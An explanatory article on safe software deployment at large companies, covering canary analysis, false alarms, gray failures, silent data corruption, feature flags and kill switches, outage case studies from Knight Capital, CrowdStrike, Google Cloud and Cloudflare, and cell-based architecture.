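Engineers who learn this stop investigating, a problem known as *alert fatigue*. Google warns that operators disable or ignore a noisy canary process. Davidovič and Beyer report incidents in which users dismissed a failed canary and released a broken version. On Azure, Gandalf stopped one team's rollout in the canary regions. The team insisted, from past experience, that the errors were unrelated to its change, and the release manager asked to bypass the decision. Gandalf stopped the rollout again at the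 next stage for the same reason. The team then investigated and found that its change was at fault.

Engineers who distrust the check can also make it less reliable. CAS learns what is normal for each program from past releases, so engineers do not have to set its thresholds. If a team assumes a failure is a false alarm and keeps retrying the release, CAS eventually classifies the dangerous behavior as normal and stops reporting it.

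Google and Microsoft both responded by adding an explanation to each verdict, with graphs and lists of the affected machines. Li and colleagues also found that teams want different balances between false alarms and missed faults. A small team may prefer to hear only about real faults, while a team that runs a critical service may accept many false alarms to avoid missing a real fault.

### Meta's Service Health Checker

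Meta set out to measure and reduce false alarms across the whole company. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes its Service Health Checker, which every code and configuration change must pass on its way into production. Each check has three parts.

A *templated query* specifies what to measure but not on which machines. An engineer writes "request error rate" once, and the deployment system fills in the canary and control machines each time, whether the canary is 1% of the fleet or a whole region. KL and colleagues consider this the most consequential design decision because it lets people write checks without understanding how rollouts work.

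The *threshold* turns the measurements into a pass or a fail. It can be a fixed limit, such as processor use below 90%, or a comparison with the control group. Engineers can allow a share of readings to fall outside the limit, and they decide what happens if data are missing.

The *phase rule*, which Meta calls a workflow predicate, determines when the check applies. A team can use it to skip a check on the smallest canaries, which get too few requests for a meaningful result, or in test environments with little traffic.

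When a check fails, most pipelines roll back, but some pause and call an engineer. The system also runs the checks of other services that the change might affect, because a team may not know which services depend on its own.

At first, many checks raised false alarms. Some had thresholds so tight that ordinary variation crossed them, and others failed because of faults in services that the checks' owners did not control. Checks also went out of date as the services changed. Engineers stopped investigating failures, and false alarms delayed releases. Loosening every threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but checks that are too loose miss real problems.

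Meta began classifying each alarm as true or false every day, using engineers' judgments and indirect signs, such as whether a team tried the same change again after a rollback. A catalog showed owners which of their checks were unreliable. Before changing a check, an owner could run the revised check on 30 days of minute-by-minute data, including known incidents, to see which faults it would have caught and which false alarms it would have raised. Meta also improved the default checks that every new service receives. Most owners never changed these, so better defaults did more good than helping individual teams write their own.

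Over one year, the false-positive rate across the company fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers checked the figure by classifying 500 randomly chosen failures themselves, and found that the automatic count understated the rate by 0.5%. This is good evidence that the alarms became more trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the checks still catch as many faults, because the engineers sampled only failed checks, which exclude any faults the checks missed. KL and colleagues stress this tradeoff between false alarms and missed faults, but publish no figure for missed faults before or after the program.

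Meta is testing a machine-learning model that predicts how likely each deployment is to fail. In the trial, which covers about 5% of Meta's services, the model recommended thresholds that were 30% looser without catching fewer faults, but service owners do not yet see its recommendations. *FIRE* (2026), a paper on testing changes with production traffic, notes that such models increasingly inform decisions about whether to proceed with a release.

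KL and colleagues say the Service Health Checker prevents a "significant number" of serious incidents a year, but they give no count. A count is difficult to produce because a release that is stopped never becomes an outage, so nobody can know how bad it would have been. Google's CAS team considered deliberately ignoring some failed checks to see what happened, but expected no clear answer because many other things affect the size of an outage. It chose instead to study past outages that CAS could have prevented with an extra feature. Davidovič and Beyer estimate that CAS has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and report that groups without it have noticeably more. Those groups may also differ in other ways, since teams that adopt canary analysis are likely to be careful about releases in general.

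## Faults that a canary does not reveal

Canary analysis catches a fault only if the fault changes something engineers measure on the canary machines before the rollout moves on. Some faults are too rare or too small to stand out in the canary's traffic. Others appear only after the canary has ended, under full load, or with a setting that nobody has tried. A fault may also harm only another service, or leave every metric unchanged. Each kind needs a different detection method, and some faults escape all of them.

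### Too rare: the rule of three

Suppose a fault strikes each request independently with probability p. The chance that n requests all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, that number must fall to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If a fault affects one request in a million, the canary must serve about three million requests. A service that handles 1,000 requests a second and sends 1% of them to the canary would need three and a half days. Conversely, after 30,000 requests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 10,000.

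Engineers also have to recognize the failure when it happens. If 0.1% of requests fail anyway, three million requests produce about 3,000 ordinary failures, and three more go unnoticed unless they look new, such as a crash in a part of the program that has never crashed before. After the release, the whole service handles three million requests in 50 minutes, so engineers who watch for new kinds of error across the fleet find many rare faults, but not those whose trigger no customer has sent yet.

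### Too small: Meta's FBDetect

A new version can also make every request use slightly more computing resources. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *FBDetect* how Meta finds such *performance regressions*. The company's serverless platform, which runs developers' code without requiring them to manage machines, has about 800 a year. The median regression raises processor use by 0.048%. About a tenth of them raise it by 0.005% to 0.01%, but together these would waste around 4,000 servers.

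The smallest change a comparison can detect is proportional to √(σ²/n), where σ² is the variance of the measurements and n is their number. A canary on 1% of the fleet collects a hundredth of the measurements, so the smallest change it can detect is ten times as large as with the whole fleet. Meta's FBDetect instead compares data from the whole fleet before and after a change. Even at Meta's size, collecting enough data to detect the smallest regressions this way would take weeks to years, so FBDetect also reduces the variance.

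It does so by measuring each subroutine, a named piece of a program, separately. If a subroutine uses 0.1% of all processor time and a change adds 0.005% of the total, the subroutine's own use rises by 5%, which is much easier to detect. Software on every server periodically records which subroutines are running, and a subroutine that appears in 8 of 100 records counts as using 8% of the processor time. Measuring subroutines separately cuts the variance by a factor of 100 to 10,000, so collecting enough data takes only hours or a few days. The smallest regression that developers confirmed was 0.005%.

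Most sudden shifts in these measurements are harmless. In one month, FBDetect's first step flagged 3.96 million of them on Meta's platform for PHP code. Its next step discards the 99.7% that go away by themselves, such as those from server failures or bursts of traffic. FBDetect then removes regular daily and weekly patterns, merges alarms that share a cause, and drops cases in which programmers only moved work from one subroutine to another. Developers received 217 reports that month and gave a clear verdict on 70, judging 49 real and 21 false.

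Such heavy filtering could discard real regressions. Yoon and colleagues searched three years of Meta's incident records and found one incident that FBDetect had wrongly filtered out, in which a large service had an error rate of 0.015%. But regressions too small to cause an incident would not be in those records. FBDetect also works only after a change has reached production. Meta tests changes beforehand with a separate system, which can detect regressions as small as 0.01%, according to *ServiceLab* (Chow, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

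### Too late, or only under full load

Long-term monitoring can find faults that develop after the bake time. FBDetect runs a separate analysis for gradual changes, which covers nine days of data at a time for Meta's advertising services. Some faults take much longer to appear, such as a Microsoft 365 defect that lay dormant for three months. By then, engineers have made many other changes that could be the cause. Even for the 217 prompt reports on the PHP platform, FBDetect and the developers together identified the responsible change in only 37% of cases, partly because many regressions come from new features made up of many changes.

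Other faults appear only when enough of the fleet has the new version. Suppose a shared database is running at 60% of its capacity, and a new version sends it twice as many queries. With 1% of the fleet updated, the load rises to 60.6%, which is too small a change for anyone to notice. The database reaches its limit when about two thirds of the fleet has the new version.

Load tests can reveal such problems earlier. Meta measures the most traffic that one server of a service can handle, and FBDetect raises an alarm if this maximum unexpectedly falls by 5% or if the service's peak traffic unexpectedly rises by 5%. In the database example, the traffic alarm would go off once 5% of the fleet had the new version, long before the database was full. Smaller increases from several services could still go unnoticed until they added up.

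Neither method helps with a setting that nobody has tried. The bug behind Cloudflare's December 2025 outage did no harm until engineers switched off a testing tool. Engineers can test each setting in both positions, but a program with 20 on-off settings has more than a million combinations.

### Visible only from outside

A new version may work well by its own measurements and still harm a service that depends on it. For example, if it starts reporting file sizes in kilobytes instead of bytes, its error rate and response time can stay the same while a billing service that reads the sizes charges too little. *Lecture 5 Failures*, from Saarland Informatics Campus, describes this type of failure, in which two services interpret something differently and neither one alone is the cause. An *end-to-end probe*, a program that carries out a whole task as a customer would and checks the result, can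 detect the mistake, but only in tasks that engineers have given it.

A *gray failure* is a partial failure that affects users but that the system's own health checks do not detect. Peng Huang and colleagues at Microsoft described the problem in 2017 from their experience with Azure. *Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019) lists some of their examples, including random packet loss, unreliable storage and memory leaks. Li and Huang (2024), in *Gray Failure*, call its key feature *differential observability*, meaning that the programs using a component detect a problem when the system's failure detectors may not. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) describes health probes that pass inside a data center while an overwhelmed firewall has kept users out for an hour. A canary comparison has the same weakness if it relies on measurements from inside the data center.

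Spare parts offer little protection, because they take over only after the system detects a failure. StorageMojo's *How high redundancy can hurt availability* (2017) retells a case from Huang's paper in which spares do harm. Cloud networks have many redundant switches so that traffic can avoid a dead one. A switch that drops only some packets still appears to work, so traffic keeps flowing through it. A request that needs answers from many servers may cross nearly every switch, so adding switches raises its chance of meeting a bad one. If each switch has a 1% chance of being in this state, that chance is about 10% for a request that crosses ten switches and about 40% for one that crosses fifty.

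One remedy is to collect evidence from the programs that use a component. A talk abstract from North Carolina State University describes Panorama, a tool that analyzes a system's code and makes its components observe one another. This still misses failures that do not appear as an error in any component.

### Hardware that slows down

Many gray failures start in hardware, not in a release, so comparing an old version with a new one does not reveal them. *Fail-Slow at Scale* (Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues, 2018) collects 101 reports, from 12 institutions, of hardware that kept working but much more slowly than it should. In one cluster of 100 machines, a network card slowed from a billion bits a second to a thousand. Tasks that communicated with the affected machine kept occupying slots on healthy machines, so new jobs could not find room and the whole cluster slowed down. Elsewhere, a fan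 stopped, the other fans sped up to compensate, and their vibration slowed the disks.

Operators needed weeks or months to find the problem in 28% of the cases, and the time is unknown in another 45%. One manufacturer tried for months at its sea-level laboratory to reproduce a slowdown that occurred only at high altitude. The reports came from engineers who remembered the incidents because they were severe, so the reports show how varied these faults are but not how common.

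*Holmes* (2025) found that in AI training clusters with tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), irregular steps, some taking more than twice the normal time, delayed training more than outright failures did. Standard health checks often miss slow machines because they mainly test whether the hardware works correctly. *GUARD* describes a system that monitors speed during training and tests machines separately. Comparing machines quickly reveals a slow one, but it does not reveal a slowdown that affects them all equally.

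### Wrong answers with no sign of an error

Some faults change no metric. A new version of an AI model, for example, may respond as quickly as before but give worse answers. The hardware equivalent is *silent data corruption*, in which a processor computes a wrong result and reports no error. *Cores that don't count* (2021) describes rare "mercurial" processor cores at Google that make such mistakes despite passing manufacturing tests. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) reports a case in which the corruption left rows missing from a database.

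A defect may affect only one part of a processor, so a small code change that uses this part more can cause many more errors. The new version is then dangerous only on the few machines with the defect, which the canary is unlikely to include. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about one in 1,000 chips at Google corrupts data silently. Meta (2025) gives the same rate. By the rule of three, a canary would need 3,000 single-chip machines for a 95% chance of including at least one bad chip. That chip would probably give no wrong output during the canary, since the median defective processor in Google's tests gave one for about every 51 days of checking.

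Google therefore keeps looking for bad hardware after deployment. For one widely used type of server, tests before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines that Google eventually detected, including ones that crash. Tests during idle time or repairs found 29%, and analysis of crashes and other suspicious events found 49%. Checks that engineers had built into important programs found the remaining 10%.

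Meta combines slow, thorough tests with fast ones. Its Fleetscanner tests machines during maintenance and covers the fleet every 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs tests lasting from milliseconds to seconds alongside customers' work and covers the fleet in days. According to The Cyber Post, Ripple found 70% of corruptions within 15 days. Fleetscanner took six months to find the same cases, but also found others.

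Programs can also check their own data with a *checksum*, a short number calculated from the data. If the data change in storage or on the network, recalculating the checksum gives a different number. But if the processor made a mistake before the checksum was calculated, the checksum matches the wrong data and does not reveal the error. The alternative is to repeat the original computation on another core. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this for selected operations, with an overhead of 2% to 6%. It detected 87% of the errors the researchers inserted when it used one core for checking, and 96% when it used four.

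### Silent corruption in AI training

Training a large AI model is especially vulnerable because thousands of GPUs combine their results at every step, so one wrong value can spread to all of them. Training may then appear to progress for weeks without improving the model. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Meta, which attributed six interruptions in 54 days to this type of fault, or one every nine days, and Google, which estimated one event every week or two. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. For a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, that is about one every eight days.

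Their system, AEGIS, uses a special checksum for multiplying matrices, the most common operation in training. If C = AB, then multiplying both sides by a column of ones, written **1**, gives

C**1** = A(B**1**)

For matrices with n rows and columns, this check needs about n² operations, while the multiplication needs about n³. But training uses low-precision numbers, and rounding can make the two sides differ even on a healthy GPU. AEGIS therefore checks each mismatch by repeating the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle and comparing the results bit by bit. It also compares results that training already computes twice for other reasons. AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%, and other methods found only one corruption that it had missed.

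ByteDance also replays failed training runs to find the GPU responsible. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives two groups of GPUs identical work and looks for the first difference in their results. Engineers must first remove every other source of variation, such as changes in the order of additions. Checking after every operation would slow a replay about eightfold, so the system first checks only at a few boundaries and then examines the suspicious group in detail. With some defective GPUs, only one replay in 100 million goes wrong.

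Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs whose error counters, clock speeds and temperatures all looked normal. A quarter of the faults appeared before deployment, but 40% appeared only around a year afterward. Zheng and colleagues blame wear from heavy computation, while Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects, some of which take time to cause errors. ByteDance's two papers also differ on how well standard tests work. Lei and colleagues say diagnostic tools catch about 70% of faulty GPUs, while Zheng and colleagues say synthetic tests miss more than 60%. The papers may describe different tests, but in both, many faulty GPUs pass.

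The true rate of silent corruption is unknown, a problem that Computer Architecture Today describes as "how to measure the silence?" Published figures count only detected errors, so they omit any chip whose mistakes occur in calculations that nobody checks.

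## Feature flags, configuration changes and kill switches

A canary cannot test code that is installed but not yet in use. Engineers often deliberately install new code switched off, behind a *feature flag*, a setting the program reads while it runs to turn the code on or off for chosen users. They can then turn the code on for a few users at a time, and off again within seconds if it fails. But the channel that delivers settings this quickly often reaches the whole fleet at once, so a bad setting can cause damage before anyone reacts.

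### How a flag works

A feature flag is a condition in the program. If the flag "new checkout" is on for a customer, the server runs the new checkout code, and otherwise it runs the old code. A rule might turn the flag on for employees, one country or a percentage of users. Each server keeps the current rules in memory and checks them on every request, so engineers can change them without restarting the servers.

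To pick that percentage, servers use a *hash function*, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text:

bucket = hash(flag name + user ID) mod 100

"Mod 100" means the remainder after dividing by 100, so each user falls into a bucket from 0 to 99. At 5%, the flag is on for buckets 0 to 4. At 20%, it is on for buckets 0 to 19, so the first users keep the feature while others gain it. Every server gets the same answer without storing a list of users. Including the flag's name reshuffles the users for each flag, so the same people aren't the first to try every new feature.

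The reshuffling also produces unintended combinations of features. Suppose a new payment page works only with a new address form, and each has its own flag set to 50%. About a quarter of users would get the page without the form. Engineers prevent this by making the form's flag a prerequisite for the page's flag. Turning off the form in an emergency then turns off the page too, which the engineer on call may not expect.

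A fault behind a flag set to 1% of users can affect more than 1% of machines. Those users' requests go to servers across the fleet, and if the new code crashes the whole program, it can take down any server that receives one of those requests. Turning a flag on in one region at a time limits this kind of damage as well.

Servers usually fetch flag rules from a separate flag service. If that service is unreachable, a running server can keep using the rules it has. A server that has just started has none, so it uses a default written into the code. The usual default is "off," because the old code is known to work. That becomes less certain the longer the old code goes unused, which is one reason old flags are a maintenance burden. If a feature has been on for everyone for a year, a server that restarts while the flag service is down will run old code that nobody has used in that time.

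### Why a kill switch is faster than a rollback

A *kill switch* is a flag or command kept ready to disable a function immediately. It changes one value, which running programs pick up in seconds. Rolling back the release instead would replace the whole program, usually batch by batch, and remove every other change in the release.

A kill switch works only if someone built one for the function that fails, and if the program runs long enough to read the new value. The rest of the program also has to work without that function. Engineers may not know whether it does, because they seldom use the switch.

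### Staged code, instant data

Many companies stage new code carefully but send settings and data everywhere at once, because settings seem less dangerous than code and some have to change quickly. But a setting can activate code that has never run before. In each of the following outages, engineers had staged one change, but something else reached all the machines at once.

| Outage | What engineers staged | What they did not stage | Time to stop the fault |
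|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | New trading code | Orders carrying a reused flag | 45 minutes |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | The security program | A file of detection patterns | 78 minutes |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | New quota-checking code | Policy data | 40 minutes |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A database permission change | A file produced from the database | 3 hours |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | A larger inspection limit | A kill switch | 25 minutes |

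### Knight Capital: a flag with two meanings

The brokerage Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the SEC, the US market regulator, reconstructs how Knight lost more than $460 million. Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The router contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg.

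In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange program that would begin on August 1. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed the last of the eight, and nobody checked. The staged installation did not reveal the problem because the orders that would use the new code did not arrive until the exchange's program began.

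On August 1, the flag activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. The router made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes from 212 customer orders.

Knight's staff then made the problem worse by rolling back the new code on the seven servers where it had been deployed correctly. Orders still carried the flag, so those servers started running Power Peg too. Turning off the flag first would have avoided this. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle SEC charges over its lack of safeguards (SEC, 2013).

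### CrowdStrike: the twenty-first field

CrowdStrike's security program, the Falcon sensor, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the computer. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files of detection patterns, which tell the sensor what suspicious behavior looks like, skipped these stages so that CrowdStrike could respond quickly to new threats.

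CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a sensor version released in February 2024. That version introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values to compare them with. The tests did not reveal the mismatch because the last field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. The first patterns CrowdStrike sent to customers had the same wildcard and worked normally.

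On July 19, 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent out a pattern that did need the twenty-first value. The company's validation software was also written on the assumption that there would be 21, so it passed the pattern. Sensors tried to read past the end of the list, which crashed Windows on more than 8.5 million machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Staying on an older sensor version did not protect customers if that version also contained the mismatch, because they received the pattern file too.

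CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Many crashed again on restarting, before they could fetch a correction, so people had to fix them by hand. It took until July 29 for about 99% of sensors to be back online. CrowdStrike now releases pattern files in stages with bake time between them, and customers can choose when to receive them. It also made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it.

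### Google Cloud: two weeks between the code and the crash

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's report on an outage that disrupted Ventrata's checkout and payments. The failure began in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorized and within its quota. On May 29, 2025, Google added a new quota check and released it region by region. The new code ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and none existed during the rollout, so every stage passed.

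On June 12, someone added a policy of that kind with some fields accidentally left blank. Google's database copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control could not handle the blank fields, so it kept crashing and restarting around the world. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. The new check had a kill switch, which they had ready after about 25 minutes and finished rolling out everywhere after 40. One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because the restarting programs overloaded its database.

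Google's engineers turn feature flags on one region and project at a time, starting with internal ones, so Google says a flag would have caught the fault before it reached customers. That would be true only if the bad policy had arrived while the flag was still off in most places, because with the flag on everywhere, the blank fields would have caused the same outage. Google's promise to copy data between regions in steps, with time to detect problems, addresses this more directly.

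Flags can also cause outages. Three weeks earlier, a configuration change had mistakenly turned off a flag that controlled how Google's virtual machines report their state. Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025) explains that safety checks should have forced a gradual rollout of the change but did not trigger. Creating machines became very slow in two US regions. Reversing the change took 26 minutes, but engineers did not start until six hours after the first alert because they first had to identify which change to undo.

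In February 2026, a configuration change to a safety filter shared by all of Google's Gemini AI models raised error rates for almost two hours, according to Google Cloud (2026).

### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare scores each request for how likely it is to come from a bot. The model that does this reads a file listing its inputs, which a database query regenerates every five minutes. In 2025, each new file went to every machine in the network. On November 18, engineers were gradually changing the permissions on that database, and the query returned duplicate entries when it ran on the parts they had updated (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally listed about 60 inputs and the program had room for 200, but the duplicates pushed the file over the limit.

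Cloudflare was running two versions of the program that handles customers' traffic. The newer one crashed, so visitors saw error pages. The older one kept serving pages but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked people.

Staging the database change made the outage harder to understand. Each run of the query might use an updated part of the database or an old one, so good and bad files alternated and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down by coincidence. Errors began at 11:28 UTC, and ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring service, recorded the first failures at about the same time. Traffic largely recovered at 14:30 after engineers sent out an old copy of the file. Cloudflare promised improvements, including more kill switches.

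The outage of December 5 started with a kill switch. React, a tool for building websites, had a flaw that let attackers run their own code on a site's servers. TechInformed reports that React's developers gave it the highest severity score, 10.0. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) shows that the company had been blocking attacks since December 2. Cloudflare was now gradually rolling out an increase in the amount of each request that its firewall could inspect. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger amount, so engineers turned off the tool's rules with a kill switch, which bypassed the gradual rollout.

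Cloudflare had used this switch many times, but never on a rule that ran other rules. The older traffic program skipped the rule as intended, then failed when it tried to read the rule's results, which did not exist. The newer program did not have the bug. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) favors kill switches, but treats this one as an example of a protection that created a new kind of failure.

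### Code Orange: Fail Small

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a program of repairs that took priority over all other work. The company already staged its software releases, but not its own configuration changes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on May 1, 2026 that the program was complete.

Its main product is Snapstone, a system that packages a configuration change, releases it gradually and reverses it automatically if measurements get worse. A package can hold a data file like November's or a single setting like December's. Cloudflare says configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases."

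The company also reviewed what each product should do when it cannot use its configuration. A program that *fails stale* keeps using the last configuration that worked. One that *fails open* skips the check and lets requests through, and one that *fails closed* refuses them. Cloudflare now prefers to fail stale where it can. If the bot file were unreadable again, the program would use the old file, or let traffic through without a reliable score if the old file were also missing.

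The right choice depends on what the check protects. Letting a few bots in does much less harm than taking a website offline, but a login system that fails open admits anyone, including an attacker who has found a way to make it fail. Failing stale is unsafe when the new configuration revokes something, such as a stolen password. It can also leave a service running unnoticed on old data for weeks unless an alarm reports that updates have stopped.

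Cloudflare has begun running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Workers, which runs customers' programs, has one copy that serves only customers on the free plan. New versions go to that copy first and reach the most critical customers last. In one week, Cloudflare started more than 50 such releases.

The remaining work concerned emergency access. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, so in both outages its engineers had trouble reaching the tools they needed for repairs. In November, customers also struggled to log in and change their settings, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that was down. The company has since given its engineers backup access to 18 key services and practiced using it with more than 200 people in April 2026.

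### An outage during the repairs

On February 20, 2026, a change made under Code Orange caused another outage. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces to other networks that it will carry traffic for them. Staff had been removing these addresses by hand when customers asked, and the company wanted to replace this risky step with an automatic job. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the job was supposed to request only the addresses awaiting deletion. It sent the filter's name without a value, so the server returned every address and the job began deleting them all.

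Tests had covered customers removing their own addresses but not an automated job doing so. An engineer stopped the job after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of the total. At that pace, it would have removed the rest in another two and a half hours. Working through the list gradually therefore limited the harm, but no automatic check stopped the job, so a person had to notice the problem. Cloudflare restored the last addresses at 23:03 UTC, about five hours after the first withdrawals. A planned system for quickly returning to an earlier configuration would have helped, but it was not ready. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, considers this unavoidable, since a known risk remains until the work to remove it is finished.

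Almost everything known about Code Orange's results comes from Cloudflare, including the prediction that a fault like November's would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. The company doesn't say how many bad changes Snapstone has stopped. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), published in December, lists only the February failure for Cloudflare, but this is weak evidence of improvement. Cloudflare called the November outage its worst since 2019. If outages that large occur at random about once every six years, there was about a 90% chance of having none in the seven months after Code Orange ended, even if the program achieved nothing.

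### When is an instant change worth the risk?

Security companies have good reason to want instant changes, because attackers can exploit a newly published flaw within hours and a customer under attack needs to block the traffic immediately. Cloudflare still values being able to update its whole network in seconds, but concluded after the two outages that this is "rarely necessary."

A rough calculation shows when a short canary stage is worthwhile. Let q be the chance that a change causes a total outage, T the length of that outage and H its harm per minute. Let d be the delay that the canary adds and a the harm per minute of waiting for the change. If the canary would catch the fault, it is worth having when

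q × T × H > d × a

Suppose one change in 1,000 causes a 30-minute outage and the canary takes five minutes. The expected outage is 0.03 minutes per change, so the canary is worthwhile if a minute of total outage does more than about 170 times as much harm as a minute of waiting. A routine change easily meets this condition because waiting does almost no harm. A defense against a serious attack already under way may not, because nobody can undo a break-in that happens during the wait.

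The changes that caused these outages were mostly routine. CrowdStrike's file collected information about possible new attack techniques, Google's policy concerned quotas, and the testing tool that Cloudflare turned off in December had no effect on customers. Cloudflare did stage the other December change, which protected customers from the React flaw. Only November's bot file arguably needed to go out quickly, and a few minutes' delay would have done little harm. An hour's bake time would have been less practical because the file changes every five minutes.

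These faults also appeared almost as soon as the new data arrived, so even a five-minute canary would probably have caught them. Knight is the exception, because real orders were needed to trigger its fault, and a canary would have helped only if it had included the eighth server.

Kill switches are harder to activate in stages, because delay defeats their purpose. Engineers can instead test each switch on a few machines in advance, including on unusual kinds of rules. The December bug had existed for years, and such a test could have found it before an emergency.

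Checks on the receiving machine add almost no delay, so they suit urgent changes too. A program that checks a new file's size and contents, and keeps the old file if the new one fails, would have kept running when it received Cloudflare's faulty November file. But such checks catch only mistakes that someone anticipated, and CrowdStrike's validation software had the same error it was supposed to find, so they work best in addition to staging.

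Staging every setting takes a lot of engineering work and slows each release. In *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)*, the newsletter writer Gergely thinks the effort makes little sense for smaller companies that need to change their products quickly. For companies as large as Cloudflare or Google, the cases support staging configuration by default and reserving the instant channel for emergencies and for settings that affect only the customer who changes them.

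## Cells and shuffle sharding

Cells are independent copies of a service that each serve only some of its customers. A staged rollout slows the spread of a bad change but does not protect against a customer whose requests crash every server they reach. Cells can limit the damage from both. Because the division into cells is permanent, it can contain a fault that no canary or alarm has detected.

### Building a service from cells

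AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* explains how to divide a service into cells. For example, if an online bookkeeping service runs on 30 machines with one database, its engineers could divide the machines into ten cells of three, each with its own load balancer and database. Ideally, cells share no data and never call one another, because problems could spread through any such link.

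The engineers first choose a *partition key*, the piece of information that determines which cell handles a request. A customer's ID suits the bookkeeping service, since almost every request contains it and customers rarely need one another's accounts. A single customer may outgrow a cell, so the key may need a second part, such as the customer's branch office. A few tasks, such as counting every invoice in the system, involve all the cells. AWS suggests sending these requests through the service's normal entry point instead of letting cells call each other.

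At that entrance, a *cell router* reads the key and forwards the request. The simplest way to assign customers to cells is to hash the customer ID and take the remainder after dividing by the number of cells. This spreads customers evenly, but going from ten cells to eleven would move 10 out of every 11 customers. A table that lists each customer's cell avoids this problem but can become very large. A compromise is to hash customers into tens of thousands of buckets and keep a table of which cell holds each bucket. Adding an eleventh cell then moves only about one bucket in eleven. A short list of exceptions lets engineers assign a particular customer by hand, for example to isolate one whose requests cause crashes.

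All the cells depend on the router, so a fault there can cut off every customer. AWS advises making the router "the thinnest possible layer," one that only forwards requests. The control plane creates cells and assigns customers to them. In one of AWS's designs, the control plane writes the assignments to a file, and each router keeps a copy in memory. If the control plane fails, the routers keep using their copies.

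### Size, growth and moving customers

Each cell has a maximum size, such as 10,000 requests a second, and the service grows by adding cells. Engineers can test one cell past its breaking point, which would be impractical for the whole service. A cell has to be large enough for the biggest customer or, if the partition key divides customers between cells, for the biggest piece. Smaller cells further limit the damage from a failure, but engineers have more of them to run and monitor. Some customers pay for a cell of their own.

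Sooner or later, a customer will need to change cells. AWS outlines four steps:

1. Copy the customer's data to the new cell, while the old cell remains in charge.
2. Put the new cell in charge.
3. Redirect requests from the old cell to the new one.
4. Delete the old data.

The second step is risky because some routers may still be using the old assignments, and the records would conflict if both cells accepted changes to the same accounts. AWS recommends running more than one cell, and building the mechanism for moving customers between cells, from the first day. An existing service can become "cell zero" behind a new router and gradually pass customers to new cells.

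Cells also provide natural stages for a rollout. A new version can go to one cell first, then to larger groups of cells, and engineers can roll it back after any step.

### What dividing by N changes

With N equal cells, a fault confined to one of them harms 1/N of customers, or 10% with ten cells and 1% with a hundred. Whether the average customer is better off depends on the kind of fault.

Suppose an undivided service loses its database for an hour each year. Ten cells have ten databases, and if each fails for an hour a year, the service has ten small outages instead of one large one, but the average customer still loses an hour. AWS argues that cells fail less often, because engineers have tested them at full size, and recover faster, because there are fewer machines to examine, but it publishes no figures to support this. The benefit is clearer for a bad release or a customer who sends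 harmful requests. Adding cells does not make these more frequent, so if the harm stays in one of N cells, the average customer's loss falls to 1/N of what it would be in the undivided service.

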